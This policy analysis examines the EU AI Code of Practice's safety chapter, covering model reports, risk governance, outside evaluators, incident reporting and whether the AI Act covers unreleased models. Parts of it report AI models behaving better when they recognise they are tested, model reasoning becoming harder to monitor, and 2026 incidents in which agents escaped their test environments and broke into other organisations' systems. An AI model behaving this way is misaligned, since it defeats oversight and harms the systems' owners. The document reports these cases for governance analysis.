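The Model Report contains the company's reasons for accepting a model's risks, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, the relevant test results, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company must give the report to the AI Office by the day of release, redacting only what national security law requires. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up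 to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The chapter doesn't require the office to approve a model before release, and the model may be on sale before anyone there has read the full justification.

The first draft would have required the report to match the documents the company used for its own decision. Some respondents objected that legal departments would then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs accepted this and removed the requirement. The concern is plausible, since a company that fears what its research might find may stop doing it. But the AI Office now reads an account written for a regulator, and has to ask for the records of key decisions that signatories keep under Measure 10.1 to see how the company actually reached its decision.

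The public may receive much less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It also requires them to leave out sensitive commercial information. Papadatos described the measure as a duty to publish. CSET read it as a narrow exception that greatly reduces public scrutiny. The wording supports CSET's reading, because the company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary and the measure gives no example of when it would be.

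The security argument for keeping details of data filtering secret also applies to other safeguards, but not to the risk tiers. A company can disclose how capable of hacking a model would have to be to trigger added safeguards without revealing how any of them works.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. Risk owners manage the risk as part of running research or products. A second group supports and monitors their work, a third checks that the whole process is adequate, and a board committee or similar body oversees it. The company must give all four enough staff, money, information and computing power.

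Companies can choose how to fill their risk management roles, but the Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient. Under this arrangement, a member of senior management who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risks, and an internal audit function supports whoever checks the process. Smaller companies can use a simpler version. The Code's second draft listed a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, among its indicators for larger companies.

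Measure 8.3 also requires a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this include staff feeling able to challenge decisions and the company not retaliating against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks. These are only examples, so a company could lack one without breaching the measure.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, sets out how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on the four roles because they most need clarification. The study examines the wording, context and purpose of the measures, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and recommends priorities and a detailed checklist. A company can still organise itself differently, but one that ignores the Commission's checklist will find it harder to argue that the Code was unclear.

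### How strong the companies' own rules are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' public frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

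A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. This figure is useful because it measures companies against what their competitors already promise, rather than against the standards of the nuclear power industry. The table gives the results for each area.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
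| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The results suggest that developers should have more freedom under some parts of the Code than others. Even the combined best practices score poorly on analysis, which supports the developers' argument that the science is immature. But they score 75% on governance. Companies already know how to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit, so uncertainty about the science is a poor reason not to. Yet only Anthropic had documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

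Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and several judged risk by comparison with their competitors. The researchers warn that such comparisons could let the whole industry lower its standards. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. The Code's changelog should bring such changes to the AI Office's attention.

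The study scored what companies had promised in public, which may differ from what they do, and it gave more credit for having a commitment than for the commitment's quality. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was also lead author of the paper that supplied the benchmark. Low scores against a demanding benchmark show that outsiders would struggle to predict from these documents what a company would do, but they don't prove that its models are unsafe.

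Stelling and colleagues also point out that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. This makes it harder to argue for secrecy under Measure 10.2, because the same companies have to publish a similar document in the United States.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and publishes an index of companies' safety practices, compared eight developers' 2025 policies with the Code. It found no public framework from three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The table shows who makes and checks release decisions at the other five. All of them except Meta have signed the safety chapter. Part of Google's entry comes from an earlier version of its policy.

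| Company and date of policy | Who decides | Who oversees the decision | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Board and an independent trust | Security programme |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Board committee that can reverse the decision | Security controls |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal governance councils | The same councils | Mentioned only as an example |
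| xAI, August 2025 | Not defined | Nobody named | None mentioned |
| Meta, July 2025 | A leadership team | Unclear | None mentioned |

The Anthropic and OpenAI policies predate the Code, so they can't show whether signing changed anything. xAI's policy came out a month after the Code and still fell short of it. The company named nobody to oversee its decisions and argued that the "expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" found by a particular benchmark. That argument is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.2, which lets a company proceed only if the risks are acceptable, however large the benefits. xAI could reply that one benchmark is only part of an assessment, but its policy did not explain how it would reach the final decision.

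### A model just below the line

Suppose a signatory adopts METR's sample tier for cyberattacks, which begins when a model solves half of the eight-hour hacking challenges. The company's new model solves 46 of the 100 it is given. At face value, this result puts the model below the tier.

The test is too small to settle the matter. With 100 challenges, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 56%, so the model's true success rate could easily be above half. Even with 400 challenges and the same success rate, the interval would run from about 41% to 51%.

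The decision therefore depends on the safety margin. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to reflect weaknesses in the tests, improvements after release and safeguards that might fail, but it sets no minimum size. If the company's earlier models gained six percentage points after release as users found better tools, a six-point margin would put the new model at 52%, inside the tier. With a three-point margin, the model would be at 49%, and the company could treat the tier as not yet reached.

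Reaching the tier would not necessarily stop the release. METR's template would then require the company to check the identity of customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities. It would also require strong protection against theft, which the company should have had in place before developing the model. Even if a company stays just below the tier, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before proceeding if it can foresee that the model will soon pose an unacceptable risk without these safeguards.

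In its Model Report, the company must give the score, explain how it ran and marked the test, include at least five random samples of the model's attempts and justify its margin. It must also state what would invalidate its conclusion, such as a new tool that raised the score above 50%. If the company later wanted to add that tool, it would have to reassess the model and update the report before releasing the change.

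The risk officer or a board committee could object to the narrow margin if the company has given them that authority. Employees could raise it internally or with the authorities. Any outside evaluators could disagree in their own reports, which the company attaches to the Model Report where confidentiality allows. The public has no formal role in the decision and might never learn the score.

The AI Office can intervene after the release. Its main powers, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, are to demand documents, evaluate the model itself and request corrective measures. If the Office repeated the test with better tools and the model solved 60 challenges, it would have good evidence that the company had underestimated the risk. Its position would be weaker if the model again solved 46 and the Office simply thought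 three points too small a margin, because it would have to show that the margin wasn't "appropriate" and the Code provides no figure to compare it with.

### Proposals for checking companies' claims

Martino Lena argues that choices like the size of this margin are value judgements that companies present as technical ones. Her first example is a test of the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it may overstate the danger. A company that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for the same model.

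She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life when companies must make such judgements. Each company would state what it decided at each point and why. The office would not prescribe the decisions, but it could compare them and question companies that made unusual ones. Developers would keep most of the flexibility they want, and their critics would get some of the comparability lost with the indicators and the common scale.

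The Code already requires part of this. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they scored their evaluations, so OpenAI's treatment of refusals belongs in its Model Report. So does her second example, OpenAI's admission that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, because the Code gives less readable reasoning as an example of what the report should contain. The list would add a common format and, if companies' answers were public too, let outsiders make the same comparisons.

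It would not show whether the answers are true. A company could describe its scoring method accurately even if it had run a careless test. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, and Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators. These teams and evaluators could watch a test or read the records behind a decision, but they would still need an agreed standard to judge whether a three-point margin was large enough.

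## When outside evaluators must test a model

A company that tests its own model chooses the tests, scores the results and decides what they mean. The Code's main check on this is Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, which requires signatories to have outside evaluators test the model as well. Stakeholders argued over this requirement throughout the drafting, and the chairs rewrote it in every version. Developers wanted outside testing to be voluntary, while safety researchers and evaluators wanted as few exceptions as possible.

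### The rule and its two exceptions

In Zacherl's copy of the Code, the duty applies separately to each systemic risk on a signatory's list. Independent external evaluators must test the model for that risk as part of the full assessment before release, unless one of two exceptions applies:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.
- The signatory could not appoint a qualified evaluator, although it searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified the evaluators it had identified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

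The duty returns whenever a later change to the model requires a new full assessment.

Outside evaluators cannot block a release, but the signatory must explain in its Model Report why it chose them and whether their findings influenced its release decision. Appendix 3.5 covers only tests of the model, so it gives evaluators no say in the size of the safety margin.

### Who qualifies and what they receive

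An evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and appropriate information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. The Code lists a PhD or three years of relevant work as indications of an individual tester's competence, so a skilled hacker without a degree could qualify. The Code does not require evaluators to be accredited or based in the EU.

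"Independent external" means that the evaluator does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and that the signatory does not control its conclusions. A fee for one test probably doesn't create financial dependence, because otherwise hardly anyone could be paid to do this work. The case is harder when an evaluator earns most of its income from one developer, and the Code doesn't limit how large that share can be.

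Outside evaluators are entitled to "adequate" resources of the same kinds as the company's own testers:

- **Access to the model:** where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and its internal signals.
- **Information:** this includes the standing instructions the model receives, relevant training data and earlier test results.
- **Time:** the 20 business days suggested for most tests include the time needed to design them and analyse the results.
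- **Support:** evaluators need enough computing power, staff and engineering help.

The signatory may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise a company could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help with outside testing.

### Access for researchers after release

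Measure 3.5 creates a separate duty once a model is on the market. The signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning of both where available. It must also publish its criteria for selecting applicants. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt, but a signatory can't avoid this duty by saying that it found no evaluators.

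Signatories also may not sue researchers or cut off their access because of their tests or publications, provided the researchers do not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. To keep this protection, researchers must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

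Appendix 3.5 contains no such protection for evaluators who test a model before release. A company that dislikes their findings can choose someone else for its next model. That gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism, especially if they need early access to stay in business.

### How the drafts changed the duty

| Version | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Sufficient independent testing, especially for the most severe risks | Independent testing where appropriate |
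| Second draft, December 2024 | Outside assessment only where a model might add to the risk from models already on the market, or the company lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk | Exploratory testing, with protection for researchers |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Outside assessment unless the model was "sufficiently safe" | Exploratory testing |
| Final text, July 2025 | Outside tests for each listed risk, with two exceptions | Free access for selected evaluators, with protection for them |

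The European Commission's second draft let a company avoid outside assessment by showing that its model was similar to any model already on the EU market. The final text is stricter because the company usually has to compare the model with another of its own.

The final text is less demanding in other ways. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have committed signatories to obtaining outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the final text keeps only the evaluations. It also drops two provisions of the second draft, which encouraged companies to let outsiders review their Frameworks and Model Reports and provided for the AI Office to recognise qualified assessors. Without that recognition, each company makes the first judgement about who is qualified to test its model.

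For testing after release, the second draft suggested a target of 30 days for granting researchers access and let them publish after 60 days' notice. The final text sets no deadline for access but shortens the normal wait for publication to about six weeks.

### Developers' objections

The chairs noted in the second draft that providers thought outside testing was too new for strict mandates and might be unnecessary and onerous. Providers also feared that it would in effect become an approval system. Some argued that the AI Act lets them choose whether to use outside testers, and Recital 114 supports them by referring to "internal or independent external testing". A company that hasn't signed the Code can still argue that good internal tests satisfy Article 55.

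Under the final text, a signatory may release a model over its evaluators' objections, so the fear of an approval system has little basis. But the AI Office may then receive a critical report along with the company's own, and few companies would want to explain why they ignored it.

Leaks are a more serious concern. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe several ways outside testing could expose secrets. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers might carry know-how between them. A version without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack.

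They think companies can probably manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, testing on site, logging what evaluators do and closing their accounts when the work ends. These precautions take staff time, and some more advanced tools for protecting secrets are not yet efficient enough for large models. The danger of leaks is therefore a good reason to restrict access to a model's internal signals, but not to give evaluators too little time.

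Four weeks of outside testing can also delay a launch, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer describe the version it sells. Companies can reduce these problems by having evaluators test a nearly finished version and checking later changes themselves, but they can't eliminate them.

The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, reports that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. People who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are especially rare. The Forum adds that evaluators' results are difficult to compare without common technical standards.

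### The case for a firm duty

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position paper from the think tank interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argue that companies relying only on internal tests are writing and marking their own exams. They cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as cases where profit motives weakened internal checks. They also note that EU law requires outside checks of medical devices, some machines and the largest online platforms.

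Large platforms are a more useful comparison than boilers. Boiler inspectors can rely on settled standards, which evaluators of AI models don't have. But the EU required yearly outside audits of large platforms when there were few established ways to audit them, so an immature field of AI evaluation is not in itself a reason to delay requiring outside tests.

Soder and Oueslati proposed outside testing by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They expected that a firm duty would assure new evaluation organisations of customers, which would increase supply and lower prices. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators and governments to help fund them. They argued that small developers, which can't hire specialists in every risk, would gain from a larger market, and that businesses that build on a model would gain independent evidence about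 it, which they have too little bargaining power to demand themselves.

The final text comes close to this proposal, since its public call stays open for 20 business days, or four weeks. It is weaker because it keeps the exception for similarly safe models and mentions the public call only as an example of an adequate search. It also creates no accreditation scheme, which could slow growth in the supply of evaluators, because a new evaluator has no official way to prove its competence to a cautious developer.

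Whether demand will create enough evaluators probably depends on the risk being tested. Many security firms could learn to test a model's hacking skills. But testing whether a model can help someone build nuclear weapons may require classified knowledge that only governments have, and more demand would not give private firms access to it.

### What developers do in practice

The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses of outside assessment. Outsiders can confirm a company's own work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can also test the model with their own methods or provide expertise the company lacks.

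Only some of this work would satisfy Appendix 3.5. Reviewing documents does not test the model, and a specialist who designs tests under the company's direction may not be independent enough. The Forum says that open-ended testing can involve the company's own staff if they are sufficiently independent, but those staff would not count as external. Its principle that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" fits the Code only if that minimum is enough for a rigorous test.

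In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' outside testing with the Code, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table shows the five that reported any outside testing. The figure for Anthropic's testing time comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Evaluators named | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported |
|---|---|---|---|
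| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | A week or less | Early version of the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine organisations | Two to three weeks | Version without safety training or filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Three to five weeks | Model with safety filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | More than five weeks | Version without safety training or filters |
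| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | Not stated | Version without safety training or filters |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. All eight models came out before the AI Office could enforce the Act, so the comparison is a baseline for judging later releases.

OpenAI's list weakens the claim that there is nobody to hire, at least for a large company. It includes specialists in biology, hacking and deception, as well as government institutes in Britain and the United States. But Apollo and the UK institute also tested Anthropic's model, so developers may be competing for the same few teams. Microsoft's red team is also on the list, but it might have difficulty passing the Code's test of independence because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

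The companies that reported the longest access named no evaluators, which makes their claims hard to check. Using public information, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days of access, while xAI reported more than five weeks. Google's outside testers chose their own methods, but Google staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. OpenAI had the final say over what its published safety report included about the outside tests, although METR published its own full report.

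Giving evaluators a week with the model doesn't necessarily breach the Code. The 20 days are an example of adequate time, and they include preparation, some of which evaluators can do before they receive the model. Even so, a week leaves little time to repeat a failed test.

### How much access is adequate

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make "adequate" more precise. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

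| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, read its reasoning and switch off filters | Its standing instructions, an outline of its data and safeguards, and the company's statements about its own tests | Best practice |
| AL2 | Retrain it on their own data and see the probabilities of its words | How the company ran its tests and configured the model's tools | State of the art |
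| AL3 | Examine and alter its internal signals | The contents of its training data and full internal test reports | Beyond the state of the art |

AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days for testing, and AL3 allows more. The researchers consider AL1 the minimum under the Code, suitable for minor updates and models with low systemic risk. They recommend AL2 for large jumps in capability and think leading developers could provide it now. They found no case of outsiders receiving AL3 access to a closed model.

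In many cases, the Code gives evaluators a good argument for more access than AL1. Outside tests must follow the same rules as internal ones, and Appendix 3.2 requires methods for drawing out a model's abilities that are at least state of the art. If the best available method involves retraining the model, evaluators who are only allowed to ask it questions can't meet that standard. A company could reply that the Code provides for deeper access only "as appropriate", so the access required may differ from one risk to another.

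### How limited access hides dangers

The simplest problem is refusal. If a model declines to explain how to make a toxin, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is following its safety training. Testing a version without that training usually answers the question. An evaluator who lacks access to such a version may report that the model is harmless, and someone could then find a way around the refusals after release.

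Evaluators can also miss dangerous behavior if they can ask only a limited number of questions. Suppose a model produces a working cyberattack once in every 10,000 attempts, and the evaluator can make only 1,000. The test has about a 90% chance of missing the attack, although criminals with more time could find it. An evaluator who can see the probability the model assigns to each word can estimate how likely it is to produce a known dangerous answer, even if that answer never appears in the test.

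Some of a model's abilities remain hidden no matter how many ordinary questions an evaluator asks. A little retraining can reveal them, which matters most for models that customers will be able to retrain. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. A model's written reasoning or internal signals may help evaluators tell whether it behaves well only because it is being observed.

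Evaluators also benefit from more information. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's own results. This was useful, but METR could have judged the assurance better if it had seen those results. Better access can also help developers, because evaluators with more time and context are less likely to overstate a danger.

### A company that finds no evaluator

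Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a model with unusually strong skills in biology. The company tells the AI Office that it could not find a qualified outside evaluator to test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The exception covers only that risk, so the company still needs outside tests for cyberattacks and every other risk on its list, unless an exception applies there too.

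A company that says it could not find a qualified outside evaluator must justify that claim in its Model Report. It should be able to show when it began looking, whom it contacted, what it offered and why each candidate declined or failed to qualify. It must also explain how the lack of an outside test affected its judgement of the risk. If it keeps the safety margin it would have used with an outside test, it will have trouble showing that it accounted for the added uncertainty.

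The AI Office, whose 2026 questions to developers covered external evaluation, could start by checking the dates. A public call takes 20 business days and most tests need another 20, so a company should begin at least eight weeks before release, and earlier if it expects long contract negotiations. If it opened the call five weeks before a fixed launch date, a candidate who applied on the last day would have only one week for testing, and the company would have caused much of the shortage itself.

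The terms of the offer matter just as much. Suppose three biosecurity groups declined because the company offered them only four days and the public version of the model. Their refusals would show that the offer was poor, since the Code entitles evaluators to adequate time and access. The Office could ask the groups why they declined and check whether other signatories had found evaluators for the same risk in the same months.

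A claim that nobody was qualified is harder to test. The company might reject a small non-profit because the group's information security is too weak for a model with dangerous biological knowledge. To judge whether that is a sound reason or an excuse, the Office could ask what security the company had demanded from earlier evaluators, and whether it had considered bringing the testers to its own offices. The company's case would be much stronger if it had begun its search three months ahead, offered full access and been turned down because every suitable team was busy.

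Once the model is on sale, Measure 3.5 requires the company to publish its selection criteria and give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. If several qualified biosecurity groups apply within weeks, the Office will have good reason to ask why the company couldn't find them before the release.

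## Incident reports and models not yet released

Some dangers appear only after a company has finished its tests, so signatories also promise to tell the AI Office when a model is involved in serious harm. Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter gives them between two and fifteen days to send a first report, depending on the harm. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and the European Commission began questioning both companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents, because model providers' duties under the Act depend on placing a model on the EU market, and research and testing before that are exempt.

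### What signatories must report, and when

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Measure 9.3, in Zacherl's copy of the Code, sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm.

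| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The signatory need only reasonably suspect that the model caused the harm. The measure counts calendar days, including weekends, although other deadlines in the chapter count business days. It allows later reports only in "exceptional circumstances", which the chapter does not define.

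The limits of two, ten and fifteen days match those in Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. The drafters added the five-day category. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) lists the events that makers of high-risk systems must report: death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. The list does not include cyberattacks.

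Under the chapter's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so a company could use this difference to claim that a break-in that damaged nothing isn't a serious incident. A signatory would have trouble making that claim, because it accepted a separate deadline for reporting cyberattacks that would have little purpose if the claim were right. A company that hasn't signed the Code could make the claim more easily because it never accepted that deadline.

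The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its role, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. To resolve an incident, it must repair the harm if possible and deal with any related systemic risk, so switching off the model may not be enough.

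Signatories must also look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, research papers and social media, and make it easy for users, downstream businesses and others to report problems to them or to the authorities. They must keep the records for at least five years.

### Deadlines, near misses and publicity

The Act itself requires incident reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed period, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, therefore has no deadline in days. Many countries have no duty to report incidents. Of the study's 105 records on incident reporting, 27 contain some form of duty or recommendation and 78 confirm that there is none.

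AI safety organisations wanted prompt reporting, and the fixed deadlines give them much of what they asked for. Developers can object that Article 55 sets no fixed deadlines, and that during an attack a company needs its engineers to work on stopping it rather than on writing a report. The legal objection has some force, but a code that only repeated the article's phrase "without undue delay" would have given companies no new guidance. The practical objection is weaker, because a company can say in its first report what it doesn't yet know.

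The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Commitment 9 doesn't require signatories to report near misses separately. They must mention near misses that form a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident, and a near miss can also oblige them to update their Model Report. Separate reports could let the AI Office act before anyone suffers harm, but because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, a broad duty could also overwhelm the Office with reports of tests that worked as intended. A duty limited to near misses outside the test environment would avoid most of that problem.

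Commitment 9 also doesn't require companies to publish anything. Companies can justify keeping the root cause secret, since publishing it might help an attacker, but they have little reason to withhold the date, the model and the kind of harm. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether companies report at all. In October 2026 the Act's Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

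In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Verification would help more with incidents that a company reports badly than with those it never mentions.

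### The break-ins and the AI Office's questions

In July 2026, an agent powered by two OpenAI models broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Next Web called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's production systems. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

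OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, an official told reporters on 31 July, according to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. A day earlier, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, that Europe's response to the OpenAI incident had been "silence". The complaint shows a drawback of confidential reporting, since outsiders can't tell whether a regulator is asking questions or doing nothing.

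Also on 31 July, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers began two days later. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

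dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the demand to the two companies on 9 October. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. Commissioner Virkkunen described the Office's requests to leading developers more generally. They covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

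In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The voluntary documents apparently lacked answers to these questions. A first report under Commitment 9 should already identify the victims and describe the company's response. The companies may not have sent a formal incident report, perhaps because they thought the duty didn't apply, or they may have sent one that the Office found incomplete. The Office may also have wanted details that Commitment 9 doesn't cover.

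### Whether the duty covers a model still in testing

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Article 2(8) supports his reading, since it excludes research, testing and development of a model before a company places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exclusion.

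Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary, also cites the definition of a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Together, these provisions suggest that a company need not report an incident involving a model it has only tested. The commentary describes this as a structural gap in the law.

The Code can't extend incident reporting to unreleased models that fall outside the AI Act. Signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope.

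The Commission accepts part of this argument. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an official told Euronews, but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That is a good reason to have such a rule, but weaker evidence that the Act contains one. An effect on the EU market is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, but the duties begin when a company supplies a model for distribution or use, and a company whose agent escapes hasn't supplied it to anyone. Scannell made a similar point about AI systems, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

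The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An accidental attack on a stranger's servers hardly fits that definition, so the exception seems to give the Commission little support.

The recitals give the Commission more support. Recital 115 calls for a report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, which suggests that lawmakers considered incidents that occur before release. Recital 114 refers to measures along the model's whole lifecycle. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission interpreted this lifecycle as beginning with the main training run and including the provider's later development of the same model. However, a recital can't override Article 2(8), and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

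The recitals and guidelines therefore help most with a model that the company has already released or releases later. For an already released model, Article 2(8) is a poor defence because it covers only testing before release. If the company releases the model later, the Commission can argue that Article 55 required the company to manage risks during development too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To allege such a failure, the Commission wouldn't have to prove that the company owed it a report in July.

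### Models used only inside the company

A company can finish testing a model and then use it for months without selling it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). Companies may use such models in their legal or personnel departments, or to help design the next model. Safety researchers worry most about that last use, because models developed by other models could be harder to understand or control. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal use.

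The wording of Article 2(1)(a) of the Act supports the developers' position. It covers companies that put AI systems into service, which can include using a system themselves in the EU, but it mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, however, points to Recital 97, under which a model that its provider builds into its own system and puts into service "should be considered to be placed on the market". This could bring many internal models under the Act, since a company usually has to build a model into some system before its staff can use it.

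Recital 97 also limits that result, because the duties shouldn't apply if a company uses its model only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would be exempt, but one that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe is harder to exempt, because the company may not be able to provide the chatbot without it. If the company uses the model only in California, however, it can argue that it hasn't put anything into service in the EU.

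Developers can also cite Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The exemption doesn't help much with a model that the developer also plans to sell. It might cover a model built only to run experiments, although it is unclear whether research for a commercial product counts as scientific.

The table gives an assessment of how strong the case for a duty to report is in each situation.

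| The model's situation | Case for a duty to report | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in the EU and tested again | Strong | Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release |
| Unreleased, but essential to a product sold in the EU | Fairly strong | Recital 97 |
| In testing and released later | Uncertain | Recitals 114 and 115 conflict with Article 2(8) |
| In testing and never released | Weak | No placing on the market |

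This leaves the public least protected when a company keeps a powerful model to itself. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) trace such problems to the Act's assumption that models and systems have clear boundaries when companies deploy them. That assumption is unreliable for agents that act by themselves, because an agent can harm people outside the company before its developer deploys it.

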